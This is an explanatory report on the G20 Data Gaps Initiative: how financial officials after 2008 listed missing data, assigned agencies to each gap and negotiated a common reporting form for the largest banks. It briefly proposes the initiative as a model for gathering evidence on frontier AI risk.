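# The G20 Data Gaps Initiative as a model for finding missing evidence on frontier AI risk

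## What the initiative is and why it is compared with AI

The G20 Data Gaps Initiative is an international programme for finding and collecting economic and financial data that authorities need but lack. Its organisers list the missing data, assign a body to work on each gap, agree definitions so that figures are comparable across countries, and report every year to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. The programme began after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set out the first list in *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (October 2009). The G20's ministers and governors endorsed the list at St Andrews, Scotland, that November, according to the IMF's conference note of the same title. The programme is now in its third phase, due to end in 2027.

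The staff claimed that events had surprised markets and policymakers in areas that existing sources covered poorly, not that bad statistics had caused the crisis. A data gap in this sense is information that authorities need to judge a risk but cannot use because nobody collects it, countries record it in ways too different to compare, it arrives too late, or its holders do not share it. During the crisis, for instance, figures on banks' cross-border exposures reached their users only after a long delay.

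Digital money is a recent example of the procedure. The IMF led this work in the third phase, and a task team of national and international experts wrote three quarterly reporting forms: one for digital currencies that central banks issue, one for issuers of stablecoins (private tokens designed to hold a steady value) and one for customers' holdings of crypto-assets. A trial collection began in July 2025, according to the IMF's progress report *G20 Data Gaps Initiative* (2025). The report's analysis is that national statisticians need an agreed method, source data and a common form before they can close any gap. The IMF's *G20 DGI Progress Reports and Other Documents* has entries for every year from 2009 to 2025.

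### The bodies and their powers

The G20 is a forum of nineteen countries, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. It has no founding treaty and no permanent staff. Its ministers can endorse a programme and ask for reports on it, but they cannot require banks to report data.

The IMF monitors the economies of its roughly 190 member countries, lends to those in difficulty and gives technical help. Of the international bodies in the initiative, it has the clearest legal right to data. Article VIII of its 1944 founding treaty, reprinted in the IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2022), lets it require information from members, including at least twelve listed items that range from gold holdings to price indices. But the same article says that no member has to supply detail that would disclose the affairs of individuals or corporations. The IMF can therefore require a country to report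 how much foreign exchange its banks hold in total, but not what one named bank has lent to another.

The IMF mostly asks members for data, even where it has the right to require it. IMF staff wrote in 2003 that it relied primarily on members' voluntary cooperation. In 2022 its executive board expanded the financial data that members must provide, with a larger set for countries whose financial sectors matter most to the global financial system. The IMF's *The Acting Chair's Summing Up* (2022) records that many directors had reservations about requiring figures on central banks' currency trading. Most noted that such data could move markets, and some preferred to leave reporting voluntary.

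The Financial Stability Board (FSB) replaced the Financial Stability Forum in 2009. It coordinates the financial authorities of the G20 and some other economies, together with the organisations that set international financial standards. Its decisions are not legally binding on its members. The FSB describes its method as "moral suasion and peer pressure", and members agree to let one another review how well they apply the standards.

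The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel serves central banks. It has published statistics on international banking for decades. Central banks and other national authorities gather and supply the data for its *Locational banking statistics* and other series. The BIS also hosts the International Data Hub, a confidential store of data on the world's largest banks.

The Inter-Agency Group on Economic and Financial Statistics coordinates the initiative day to day. The IMF, which chairs the group, set it up in late 2008 with the BIS, the European Central Bank, Eurostat (the EU's statistical office), the OECD, the United Nations and the World Bank. The IMF's *The Third Phase of the G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-3) Delivers Insights* (2025) also lists STATAFRIC, the African Union's statistical institute, as a member. The group's tasks include identifying gaps, checking who is already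 responsible for the subject, and deciding which agency should take on each gap. It meets about once a quarter, mainly by video, according to the IMF's web page *G20 Data Gaps Initiative*. It has no authority over any government or firm.

The power to require data lies with national authorities: bank supervisors, central banks, statistical offices and the governments behind them. In the U.S. Code, *Obtaining and furnishing information to the Fund*, a provision from 1945, lets the president require any person, including a company, to supply data essential to a request the IMF makes under Article VIII. The government can subpoena anyone who refuses, and a federal court can punish further refusal as contempt. But the government may not pass on to the IMF any detail that discloses that person's affairs, so the IMF receives totals rather than a company's own figures. An official who leaks the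 information faces a fine or up to five years in prison.

This arrangement works well enough for national income or the balance of payments. It is of little use for finding out how one named bank depends on another in a different country, so the negotiators of the common form for the largest banks had to find another arrangement. The initiative creates no new legal duty, and economies take part voluntarily. In the third phase, a government may report that it accepts that a gap exists but lacks the resources to address it.

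### Some terms from finance

An exposure is the amount a firm could lose if someone else fails to pay or an asset loses value. A bank that has lent $2 billion to a property company has an exposure of up to $2 billion to it. A second bank can be exposed to the same company without lending to it, if it has sold insurance against the company's default through a contract called a credit default swap. Such a contract can exist without many people outside the two parties knowing about it. The IMF and FSB staff thought that poor statistics on these swaps had hidden an important part of how risk moved between firms.

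Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than a firm's own funds would buy. One common measure divides assets by equity, the owners' stake in the firm. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of equity has leverage of 25, and a 4 per cent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its equity. With $10 billion of equity, the same bank would have leverage of 10 and would still have $6 billion of equity after the same loss.

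Maturity mismatch means a firm's debts fall due sooner than its assets pay out. Suppose a bank holds twenty-year mortgages and funds them with loans it must renew every night. If its lenders decline to renew, it can run out of cash by the next day, even if every homeowner is paying on time.

Interconnectedness refers to the links through which one firm's trouble reaches another. If bank A cannot repay bank B, and B needed that money to repay bank C, then A's failure hurts C even if A and C never dealt with each other. Firms with no contracts between them can also be linked by the assets they hold. When many large institutions own the same kind of bond, which traders call a crowded trade, a hurried sale by one lowers the value of the others' holdings.

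Non-bank finance is lending and investment by funds, insurers and other firms that are not banks. A fund that takes savers' cash, promises to return it on demand and lends it to companies for thirty days has the same kind of maturity mismatch as a bank. Regulators used to call the riskier part of non-bank finance shadow banking.

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one institution or market spreads and disables the wider system. For example, a highly leveraged fund has to sell its bonds, and the price drops. A bank holding the same bonds then loses its overnight lenders and stops lending to businesses that had nothing to do with bonds. No single firm's accounts would have warned of this. Suppose bank C has lent to bank B, which depends on bank A. C's books show that B is repaying on schedule, but not that B depends on A. C's supervisor could examine those books carefully and still miss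 the danger. This is why much of the initiative involves combining records from different firms and countries.

### Residence and consolidated figures

Another difficulty is how statisticians assign money to countries. Most international statistics go by residence, meaning the country where an office or company is located. The IMF's surveys of cross-border portfolio and direct investment work this way, as do the basic BIS locational figures on banks. Residence is a sensible basis for measuring what the people and firms in one country owe to the rest of the world, but a poor one for judging a bank with offices in forty countries.

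In 2012 the BIS gave the example of a Brazilian bank whose Cayman Islands subsidiary borrows money. Statistics based on residence count the debt as Caymanian and leave it out of Brazil's figures, even though the parent bank may have to repay it under a guarantee. Statisticians can instead classify debt by nationality, the term McGuire, von Peter and Zhu use in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics*. The BIS then looks through any intermediate owners to the controlling parent and counts the debt as Brazilian.

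Consolidated figures apply this idea to a whole banking group. They combine the head office with its branches and subsidiaries and leave out what these owe one another. Central banks began to ask for them in the 1970s, when banks were expanding in offshore centres. To see the difference, suppose a German bank sends $10 billion to its London branch, and the branch lends the money to a company in New York owned by a Japanese group.

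| How statisticians count | What the figures show |
|---|---|
| By residence | Germany has a claim of $10 billion on the United Kingdom; the United Kingdom has a claim of $10 billion on the United States |
| Consolidated on the lender's side | German banks have a claim of $10 billion on the United States |
| Consolidated on both sides | A German banking group has a claim of $10 billion on a Japanese group |

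The residence figures count the same money twice and suggest that Germany's risk lies in Britain. The BIS's consolidated banking statistics correct this by tracing the lender to its headquarters. One version also assigns each claim to the guarantor's country, but it would show the Japanese parent only if the parent had guaranteed the claim. The figures in the last row are hard to obtain because, according to the BIS's *Residence and nationality in international financial statistics*, few datasets consolidate both lender and borrower. This is why the hub's confidential data are valuable. Supervisors use them to monitor exposures to particular counterparties and dependence on particular sources of funding.

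Consolidation also has drawbacks. A group total does not show which office holds the cash, which matters because in a crisis a government may stop a local subsidiary from sending money to its parent. The published figures combine all the banks of one nationality, so a reader cannot tell whether a dozen German banks made the loans or only one.

### The three phases

The initiative has kept the same procedure for seventeen years, but its subjects have changed a good deal. The first phase mostly produced concepts and methods, along with some better statistics. The second aimed to collect and publish data regularly. The FSB's *Addressing Data Gaps* explains that this phase ended six months late because of the pandemic. G20 leaders welcomed the plan for the third phase in November 2022, and most of the work started in 2023.

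| Phase | Dates | Recommendations | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009–2015 | 20 | Build-up of risk in the financial sector; cross-border financial links; vulnerability of domestic economies to shocks; communication of official statistics |
| Second | 2015–2021 | 20 | Risk in the financial sector; vulnerabilities, interconnections and spillovers; data sharing and communication |
| Third | 2022–2027 (planned) | 14 | Climate change (7); distribution of household income and wealth (2); financial technology and financial inclusion (3); access to private and administrative data, and data sharing (2) |

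Not every recommendation corresponds to a separate gap. The first item in both lists of twenty is the mandate for the programme itself, and the FSB's side-by-side comparison shows that many subjects carry over from one phase to the next, including the largest financial institutions, securities, government finance and property prices. Twenty-five economies take part in the third phase: the G20's nineteen countries and the EU, plus Hong Kong, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain and Switzerland.

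### The comparison with frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, hold much of the evidence on what their models can do, on incidents, and on how their staff use unreleased models. Governments and independent evaluators work from what a developer publishes or agrees to show them. They may also not know that a particular test or internal log exists, and so not ask for it. Financial officials after 2008 had a similar problem with complex financial products and hidden links between banks. Through the initiative, they began by asking the people who had needed data what they had lacked, and then found a body to define and collect each item. They also had advantages that may not carry over to AI. Banks already needed licences, kept accounts under common rules and sent regular returns to supervisors who could demand more. A similar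 exercise for AI would have to establish which public authorities, if any, can require the equivalent from developers, and how far voluntary cooperation would make up for a lack of such powers.

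## How the missing data were listed, 2007–2009

For the first year and a half of the crisis, officials dealt with missing information one market at a time, and nobody had a general list of what was missing. In April 2008 the Financial Stability Forum recommended that banks disclose more about their holdings of complex assets. That September the Committee on the Global Financial System, a forum of central banks that meets at the BIS, set up a working group on its statistics for credit default swaps.

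The Inter-Agency Group began listing the missing data early in 2009. Its members asked data users in their own organisations where the figures had fallen short, and identified four areas: the financial sector, the balance sheets of households and other non-financial sectors, house prices, and instruments that transfer credit risk. The group regarded these conclusions as provisional, according to the IMF's *Statistical Developments Arising from the Global Crisis* (2009). In February, before the G20 asked for a list, the head of the IMF's statistics department, Adelheid Burgi-Schmelz, presented the group's draft to the heads of the G20's statistical offices.

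### How existing indicators had performed

The IMF already had a set of figures for spotting weak financial systems, the Financial Soundness Indicators, which it began work on after the crises of the 1990s. Most are ratios for a country's banks as a whole, such as capital to assets or bad loans to total loans, and others cover companies, households and other parts of the economy. One way to find gaps was to check whether these figures had given any warning.

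In March 2009, seven IMF staff members reviewed the information that officials used to judge both single institutions and whole financial systems. Their paper, *Addressing Information Gaps* (Mulder, De Imus and colleagues, 2009), included a first analysis of how useful individual soundness indicators had been, which found that some had foreshadowed the crisis well and others less well. Its main proposals were to rebuild the set of soundness indicators around those that give earlier warning, to have large banks disclose their exposures in more detail, and to make privately traded derivatives more transparent.

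The following month, the IMF published a quantitative test in a chapter of its *Global Financial Stability Report*. The IMF's *Press Points for Chapter 3* (2009) says the aim was to help policymakers identify a systemic event early enough to contain it. The economists checked which ratios had singled out the institutions that later proved vulnerable in a sample of large international ones. Leverage and return on assets did best. The capital-to-assets ratio and bad-loan figures had no predictive power.

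The trade publication Risk.net gave some of the averages in *IMF: leverage best for determining bank bailouts*. Between January 2005 and June 2007, debt averaged 7.6 times common equity at banks that never needed government support, 9 times at commercial banks that did, and 13.7 times at American investment banks that did. Return on assets was 1.2 per cent at the banks that needed no support and 1.6 per cent at the rescued banks, so the rescued banks had looked more profitable. Bad loans probably failed as a signal because a loan is counted as bad only after the borrower has fallen behind.

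The economists ran this test in hindsight, knowing which banks governments had rescued, and a supervisor cannot tell from a gap between two averages how many sound banks would have been flagged too. The test did suggest that ordinary accounts had contained some of the warning signs. Even so, the IMF was slow to change its list. Officials who met in Basel in April 2010 preferred to wait until bank supervisors had agreed new rules on capital and liquidity, according to the IMF's *Summary of the Proceedings of the High-Level Conference on Financial Crisis* (2010). The IMF updated the indicators in 2013, according to *To Plug the Gaps*, a later article in its magazine.

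### The request and the users' conference

A G20 working group on international cooperation and the integrity of financial markets formally asked the IMF and the FSB to explore the gaps and bring proposals to the finance ministers and central bank governors. The October report by IMF and FSB staff dates this request to April 2009, but the IMF's conference papers date it to March. The ministerial committee that advises the IMF endorsed the request in April.

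The IMF and the FSB then invited users of the data to a conference in Washington on 8 and 9 July. By users they meant people who analyse financial stability, though some of the statisticians who compile the figures came too. Officials from central banks, finance ministries and regulators in 24 countries and territories took part, along with staff of the international organisations. The list of participants in the IMF's *Users Conference on the Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009) includes nobody from a bank, a fund or an insurer.

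The organisers built each session around a question. One question was what information officials needed to judge the health of the most important institutions. Another was in which markets they had too little information about prices, volumes and exposures, such as the markets for credit default swaps or loans between banks. The final session was about priorities.

Users most wanted data on the largest institutions, because a fairly small number of them had carried the risk around the world. One idea was for an international agency to compile data on the fifty or so largest. Because the law prevents some supervisors from sharing their data, participants also discussed relying on published accounts and making accounting rules more consistent. Some felt they still knew too little about what large institutions headquartered abroad were doing in their countries.

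The users suggested starting with a short list of required disclosures for systemically important non-banks: assets, capital, maturity mismatches and large exposures. They also wanted more detail behind the averages. Some requests would be cheap to meet. For instance, many central banks already had figures on the volume of lending between banks and could publish them. Most of the other requests would cost money, so the participants agreed that someone would have to weigh costs against benefits and set priorities, according to the IMF's *Summary of Key Points Made at the Users Conference* (2009).

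Consulting the users seems to have changed the list. The Inter-Agency Group's four provisional areas had no heading for links between institutions in different countries. By October these links were one of the main headings, and IMF and FSB staff described the need to understand them as "a very clear message from the consultations". After the conference, the staff consulted the Inter-Agency Group and the experts who had attended as they wrote their report. The staff found differences of emphasis but broad agreement on where the gaps were. They finished the report on 29 October, nine days before the ministers and governors met in Scotland.

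### Twenty recommendations under four headings

The first recommendation was for the staff to return with a plan and timetable by June 2010 and to report every year after that. The other nineteen fell under four headings.

Six concerned the build-up of risk in the financial sector. Officials had not known how much leverage there was or where, especially in firms and products that regulators supervised lightly or not at all. They also could not tell who would bear the losses once banks had passed on their risks through swaps and securities. The staff thought that averages had concealed problems too, because a country's banks can look sound on average while a few are close to failing.

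Seven recommendations dealt with cross-border links. The staff described the connections between large banks and the crowded trades those banks had entered. They also described positions at ordinary companies that the authorities at home did not know about. In some emerging economies, small and medium-sized exporters had taken on currency risk through derivatives that their counterparties booked abroad. Other companies had borrowed through offshore entities, and in some economies the authorities learned of these loans only when the crisis worsened and the debts came back onto the companies' own balance sheets.

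Five recommendations were about how vulnerable domestic economies were to shocks. To judge this, officials need to know what households, companies, banks and the government each own and owe, and how property prices are moving. In 2010, IMF and FSB staff found that all but one of the G20's advanced economies published financial balance sheets for each sector, but none of its emerging economies did. The BIS's data bank had house price indices for thirteen G20 economies but a commercial property price index for only one, according to the IMF and FSB background note for the Basel meeting.

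The last recommendation was about communication. Some of the information officials had wanted during the crisis already existed. According to *IMF Works to Plug Data Gaps Exposed by Crisis* (Ramirez-Djumena, 2009), Burgi-Schmelz told the July conference that official agencies had held important data that users did not know about, and that private suppliers had done better at making their databases attractive. In April 2009 the Inter-Agency Group had opened a public website, Principal Global Indicators, to put the main figures for the G20 economies in one place. The recommendation was to improve this site. People in more than 150 countries visited it in March 2010. The visits are evidence of interest, but they do not show that the officials who had missed the data in 2008 would now find them.

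Nearly all the recommendations named a body to do the work, but few committed it to produce data. They usually asked it to "investigate", "consider" or "encourage". Apart from the staff's own reporting duty, only two recommendations had dates. The World Bank was to open a database of public debt in 2010, and the FSB was to convene the authorities that would draft a common form for the largest institutions by the end of that year.

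### Leverage, swaps, links and large non-banks

In recommendation 4, the staff asked the BIS and the IMF to finish developing measures of leverage and maturity mismatch for the whole financial system. A bank's leverage is easy to calculate from its accounts, but a total for many firms can hide the one in danger. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets, but the first has $10 billion of equity and the second has $2 billion. Their combined leverage is about 17. A 3 per cent fall in asset values would leave the second bank insolvent, even though the two banks' combined equity would still be $6 billion.

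The BIS had made more progress with maturity mismatch. Its economists had used the international banking statistics to estimate the funding gaps on banks' international balance sheets. These gaps seemed to build up slowly, so officials could in principle watch them grow. But the statistics covered only banks' international business, and mostly only what was on their balance sheets. In the May 2010 plans, IMF and FSB staff judged that collecting more aggregate data was unlikely to capture system-wide leverage reliably. Measuring it would take data on individual institutions and their links, and a way to estimate how leveraged firms affect one another when they have to sell at the same time. The IMF meanwhile turned to the sectors with the least information, such as hedge funds and short-term lending markets. The two bodies aimed to finish by June 2011.

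Recommendation 5, on credit default swaps, was much easier. The BIS had published half-yearly figures on these contracts since 2005, using reports from the central banks of the main financial centres. The working group of September 2008 had already decided what to add, and its parent committee had approved the changes in June 2009, four months before the staff wrote their report. From June 2010 the central banks were to give a finer breakdown of who was on the other side of the contracts, with separate figures for hedge funds and for central counterparties, the clearing houses that stand between buyer and seller. From June 2011 they were to add more detail, including the counterparty's region and the kind of debt the contract insured.

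The work could move quickly because the form, the reporting institutions and the agreement were already in place. But its aim was limited. For example, the new figures would show how much protection banks had bought from hedge funds as a group, and would not show that a particular insurer had sold protection to half the world's large banks.

Recommendations 8 and 9 were meant to cover that level. In the eighth, the staff asked the FSB to look into better sharing of information on links between individual institutions, possibly through supervisory colleges, where the supervisors of an international bank meet. In the ninth, they recommended a common draft template for reporting the exposures of systemically important institutions to different countries and financial sectors. The staff argued that if every large institution reported in the same way, an international body could add up the results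 and see where exposures were concentrated. Ideally, the data would cover trading positions, loans and funding, on and off the balance sheet.

The FSB set up a working group for both recommendations in March 2010. Aerdt Houben of the Dutch central bank chaired it, and its nearly thirty members included supervisors, statisticians, crisis managers and legal experts. They divided the work into what data authorities needed, where the data might already exist, and what the law allowed them to share. They also had to justify each need with a concrete example from the crisis or a plausible hypothetical case. IMF and FSB staff expected this requirement to keep the work on the important gaps. It is one of the more useful parts of the procedure, since the group could easily have asked for everything. At Basel, some officials worried that banks might adjust their behaviour to the format of the data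 collected. The negotiations over the template lasted for years.

Recommendation 14 concerned large non-banks and revived an idea from October 1998. That month the G22, a short-lived group of finance ministers and central bank governors, received a report calling for a working party on the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds and other institutional investors. The working party was to form "as soon as possible" and study how to compile and publish the data, with the BIS banking statistics as a model. Nobody took the proposal forward, and in 2009 the staff did not explain why. They worded their own recommendation cautiously. The Inter-Agency Group was to revisit the G22's recommendation and examine whether it was feasible to develop a template.

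So officials had known about this gap for a decade before the crisis without closing it. Identifying missing data was evidently not enough to get them collected. The annual reports to ministers in recommendation 1 partly addressed this, because officials would now have to list any abandoned item as unfinished. But the 2010 plan for non-banks included only an inventory of existing sources, a paper on concepts and a workshop, and data on these firms remained a problem long afterwards.

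### Sorting the gaps and setting dates

In October 2009 the staff separated the recommendations that strengthened existing work from those that started something new, and ranked only the new ones. They gave the highest priority to measuring aggregate leverage and maturity mismatch, collecting information on the links of systemically important institutions, and identifying the cross-border activities of non-banks. The G20 endorsed all twenty recommendations in November and asked for the plan.

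Senior officials met in Basel on 8 and 9 April 2010 to discuss how to carry out the recommendations. IMF and FSB staff showed the officials a table that sorted the data gaps into three groups by how much groundwork each still required. In the first group, statisticians had agreed concepts and collected data regularly, but the data needed to be broader, timelier or more detailed. In the second, which included property prices and tail risk (the risk of extreme losses), they had the concepts but collected little data. In the third, someone first had to work out what to measure. By May the staff had reduced the table to two groups, moving tail risk into the one that needed new concepts and property prices into the one with an existing basis.

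| Heading | Concepts and collection exist, but need improvement | Concepts need development first |
|---|---|---|
| Build-up of risk | Soundness indicators (2), credit default swaps (5), securities (7) | Tail risk and concentrations (3), leverage and maturity mismatch (4), structured products (6) |
| Cross-border links | International banking and portfolio statistics (10, 11), countries' foreign assets and debts (12) | Links between the largest institutions (8, 9), cross-border exposures of companies and non-banks (13, 14) |
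| Domestic vulnerability | Sector accounts (15), government finance (17), public debt (18), property prices (19) | Distribution of income and wealth (16) |
| Communication | Principal Global Indicators website (20) | None |

The left-hand column held eleven recommendations and the right-hand column held eight. All three top priorities depended on items in the right-hand column. Alfredo Leone, the IMF official who co-chaired the Basel meeting, concluded that the most challenging gaps were among the most significant and were also the least understood.

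Even the items in the left-hand column involved long waits. Five of the twenty G20 members did not yet contribute to the BIS's international banking statistics, and the BIS had not formally invited two of them. The IMF surveyed cross-border portfolio investment annually, and the results appeared about a year late. In March 2010 the IMF's board decided that countries subscribing to its main data standard should report their foreign assets and debts every quarter, but gave them four years to comply.

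Some officials at Basel thought better government finance statistics were not a high priority, because the existing figures, though imperfect, were probably good enough to reveal a problem. Others worried about the cost of producing balance sheets for every sector. The staff kept both recommendations but allowed countries different timetables, depending on their resources and how developed their statistics were.

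The action plans of May 2010 gave each recommendation, or pair of related ones, a short note on the lead agency, recent progress and next steps. Some steps had dates and an identifiable product, such as the new swap data, while others were scheduled conferences. The staff also asked ministers and governors to support more money and people for statistics, and warned that some economies might need stronger legal powers to collect data. IMF staff were to visit G20 economies individually before the next report. The IMF and the FSB presented the plans in June, according to the IMF's *Summary of the Proceedings of the G-20 Senior Officials Conference* (2011).

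### How far missing data explained the crisis

The staff's view that poor statistics had not caused the crisis predated their report. The Inter-Agency Group had reached it provisionally in the first months of 2009, before the users' conference, and Leone repeated it when he introduced the conference's first session. The view came first from the agencies that produce the statistics, which is a reason to look for other evidence. John Lipsky, the IMF's second-in-command, was less reassuring at the same event, saying that many studies had confirmed the important role of information gaps in "our collective failures to identify fully the buildup of risks", as Ramirez-Djumena reported.

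The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office later gave some support to both views. It found that the IMF had not discussed the decline in American mortgage lending standards until the crisis had erupted, and had been relaxed about rising leverage and the rapid growth of shadow banking. Better statistics might not have changed the minds of people who saw little danger in trends they already knew about. But the office also found that stress tests had been unable to capture the weaknesses created by new and complex instruments. More detailed data could have helped with that.

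Philipp Hildebrand, then head of the Swiss central bank, thought the larger problem was banks so big that governments could not let them fail. According to an IMF news report, he said better data would not solve the problem once such banks were already failing. The initiative could at best give authorities more time to act.

A deeper problem was the lack of an agreed statistical framework for financial stability. Statisticians record the income, spending, assets and debts of a whole economy using an international standard, the System of National Accounts. Because one sector's debt is another's asset, an omission tends to show up as two figures that don't match. IMF and FSB staff acknowledged that there was no comparable framework yet for risks to the financial system, although work on the main concepts and indicators was under way.

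José Viñals, who ran the IMF's monetary and capital markets department, explained the consequences at the July conference by comparing financial stability work with monetary policy. Central bankers had a fairly settled definition of price stability, along with models and tools for judging inflation. People working on financial stability had a vaguer goal, less developed models and tools, and much larger gaps in their data. He argued that filling the data gaps would achieve little unless the goal, models and tools also received attention.

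Without a framework, the staff had to build their list largely from experience. The organisers of the July conference asked which gaps had mattered most in the build-up to the crisis, and the answers concerned the markets that had just failed. Asking this is a good way to find the gaps exposed by the last crisis, but it is less useful for finding those that will matter in the next. The users recognised that a better framework would help them decide which data to collect, but that they needed better data to test and refine the framework.

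For tail risk, IMF and FSB staff dealt with this by seeking agreement on a measure before anyone asked banks for more statistics. Their working definition was the risk of large, unexpected losses for the financial sector as a whole. They wanted the definition to be flexible enough to cover kinds of risk that had not yet emerged. They also drew up a table of competing models that used company accounts, loans between banks or market prices.

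## Negotiating a common reporting form for the largest banks, 2010–2017

Under the 2009 recommendations, the FSB's working group had until the end of 2010 to draft a common reporting form for the largest institutions. The draft took about nine months longer and appeared in October 2011 in the FSB's consultation paper *Understanding Financial Linkages* (2011).

The group started with banks and left insurers and hedge funds to separate projects. Its form, the common data template, was for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure could damage the world financial system. Bank regulators expected to name 28 of them at first, and the FSB thought some other large banks might have to report too.

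### Four questions and five kinds of risk

The group designed the form around four questions. What information about the links between the largest banks had been missing before and during the crisis? Since the next crisis would probably have a different cause, was there a compelling case for collecting data beyond what had been missing in this one? How would better data improve decisions? How could the group build on banks' existing reports to keep the added cost low?

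The group answered the question about the crisis by describing five kinds of risk that existing data had covered poorly. One was concentration risk, the danger of holding too much of one kind of asset. Official statistics had not been detailed enough to show how much the large banks had put into structured products, securities built from pools of loans. Another was market risk. When the prices of these products collapsed, officials did not know how much each bank would lose if they fell further.

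Funding risk is the danger that a bank's lenders will stop lending. During the crisis, officials could not easily tell which banks depended on lenders likely to leave quickly, such as money market funds, which lend investors' cash for short periods. Contagion risk, the danger that one bank's failure will bring down others, was also hard to assess, because the available figures arrived late and described links between whole countries' banking systems. Sovereign risk is the danger that a government will not repay its debts. After governments rescued banks, investors began to doubt that some of those governments would repay, and there was little consistent information about which banks held their bonds. European authorities had to collect and publish it specially, as part of their stress tests of 2010 and 2011.

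The group said less about which other risks might matter next time. Joseph Tracy of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who later chaired the work, admitted that such risks were hard to identify. In *FSB Working Group on Data Gaps Implementation* (2016), he argued to securities regulators that a form covering the whole balance sheet would leave officials better prepared. A bank has to put every asset somewhere on such a form, so even an unexpectedly large "other" category might lead a supervisor to ask what was in it.

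The group expected supervisors to use the data to compare each bank with its peers and to notice when several banks were taking the same risk. In a crisis, a government could estimate who else would be hurt if it let a bank fail. The FSB conceded that nobody could know whether officials would have acted differently in 2008 with the missing data. To limit costs, the group borrowed definitions from the BIS banking statistics and the national accounts where it could.

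### Four types of data

The draft form had four parts. One, institution-to-institution data, would show how much a named bank owed to, or was owed by, another named institution. Each bank would list its 50 largest counterparties (the other parties to its loans and contracts) and break down its exposure to each by eight kinds of instrument. It would report the exposures before and after subtracting collateral and hedges. Later it would list its 50 largest providers of funding and say how soon it had to repay them. The FSB wanted these lists weekly or monthly, within three days.

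Institution-to-aggregate data would show a bank's total position towards a country, sector, currency or type of instrument. For example, officials could see how much Italian government debt a bank held, or how much it had borrowed from money market funds. Banks would report these figures every quarter, within four weeks.

The structural data described the bank itself, including its capital, income and bad loans, and the services that would be hard to replace if it failed, such as processing payments. They also included a map of the companies in the bank's group. Without such a map, officials might treat loans to two subsidiaries of the same parent as loans to unrelated borrowers.

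Banks would produce the remaining data only on request. The FSB proposed five days' notice for figures agreed in advance, such as a bank's exposure to a particular company. It also proposed a six-step procedure, adapted from the European Central Bank's, for requests about problems that nobody had foreseen. Whoever wanted the data would first have to check that they did not already exist. The last step was a review, after which the authorities might add the item to the regular form.

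The institution-to-aggregate data could have been very large, because the FSB wanted to combine five categories. With 30 countries, 12 sectors, 10 instruments, 7 currencies and 5 maturity bands, the full table would have 126,000 cells for each bank, though many would be empty. The FSB also offered an alternative with two smaller tables. One would combine country, sector and instrument, with 3,600 cells, and the other instrument, currency and maturity, with 350. This would remove about 97 per cent of the cells, but officials could no longer break down a country's figures by currency.

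### Ten questions for the data to answer

The FSB also gave ten examples of questions that officials could answer if banks supplied enough detail. The draft's definitions show which items each question depended on.

| What officials wanted to know | Items needed from the form |
|---|---|
| Which banks are heavily exposed to one country's government or another country's banks, and how much have they hedged? | Exposures by country and sector, before and after hedges |
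| Which banks have large mismatches of currency or maturity? | Exposures and funding by currency and maturity |
| Are the large banks all building up commercial property loans in the same country? | Exposures by country, sector and instrument |
| Are they increasingly exposed to the same debtor, and what would one bank's failure do to the others? | 50 largest counterparties; capital |
| Are links between banks and hedge funds growing? | Exposures by sector, with hedge funds shown separately |
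| How many dollars have companies in one country borrowed from these banks, and when must they repay? | Exposures by country, sector, currency and maturity in one table |
| Which banks would suffer most in a run on a large money market fund? | 50 largest providers of funding; funding by sector |
| Is banks' market funding becoming shorter in some currencies? | Funding by instrument, currency and maturity |
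| Which banks fund themselves in the same way as a bank that is failing? | Funding by instrument and provider |
| Which banks would be hard to replace in euro payments or in dollar services for other banks? | Structural data on services |

Checking the cheaper options against these questions shows what they would miss. The FSB had asked banks to compare the cost of reporting 7 sectors and 12, but only the longer list separated hedge funds from other non-banks, so officials could not answer the question about hedge funds with the shorter one. They also could not answer the question about companies' dollar debts with the two smaller tables, because neither contains both country and currency.

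Several of the questions came from the recent crisis. The FSB gave the examples of Lehman Brothers, Northern Rock, the insurer AIG and the Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund. All had failed or needed rescue in 2007 or 2008.

### Three loans to one insurer

The question about common debtors is the clearest case for pooling data. Suppose three banks in three countries have capital of $40 billion, $50 billion and $60 billion, and lend $6 billion, $7 billion and $8 billion to the same insurer. The loans equal 15, 14 and about 13 per cent of the banks' respective capital. Each bank would survive even if the insurer repaid nothing, so each supervisor, seeing only its own bank's loan, would find it tolerable.

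Pooled data would show that the insurer owes the three banks $21 billion. Suppose it could raise $10 billion in cash at short notice, enough to repay any one of the banks but not any two. If the loans are repayable on demand and one bank asks for its money, the other two have good reason to ask for theirs quickly. None of the supervisors could see this danger from their own bank's records. According to the FSB, national regulators typically did collect data on their own banks' large exposures, and the major gap was in links across borders.

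The lists of 50 would still miss many exposures. Suppose another twenty reporting banks have each lent the insurer $500 million, and each has at least 50 larger counterparties. The banks have now lent the insurer $31 billion, but the pooled lists still show only $21 billion. The FSB considered having banks report on ten extra counterparties named by the authorities, but this would help only if someone already suspected the insurer.

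How banks ranked their counterparties also affected which ones they reported. When reporting began, they ranked them by the sum of potential exposure on derivatives, short-term placements of money, and holdings of securities the counterparty had issued. *Overview of data on G-SIFIs* (Oung, 2013), a presentation by a member of the FSB's secretariat, does not include ordinary loans in this sum. If the three banks had no other dealings with the insurer, it might therefore appear on none of their lists, even though they had lent it $21 billion.

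Some lenders do not report at all. In *Monitoring systemic institutions for the analysis of micro-macro linkages and network effects*, Tissot and Bese Goksu point out that a number of G-SIBs are headquartered in countries outside the project. If the bank with the $8 billion loan were one of them, the pooled total would be $13 billion.

The lists also would not show how forced sales might spread losses between banks. The FSB thought this route was as important as direct lending and expected the institution-to-aggregate data to provide some information about it.

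### The supervisors' earlier collection

The working group could build on a similar data collection that the Senior Supervisors Group had started in October 2008, the month after Lehman Brothers failed. The Senior Supervisors Group brings together the supervisors of the largest financial firms, and by January 2014 its members came from ten countries. It asked each bank for its twenty largest exposures to other banks, non-bank financial firms and ordinary companies, so the collection became known as the "Top 20". Thirteen banks were reporting by the end of November 2008, and nineteen by 2011.

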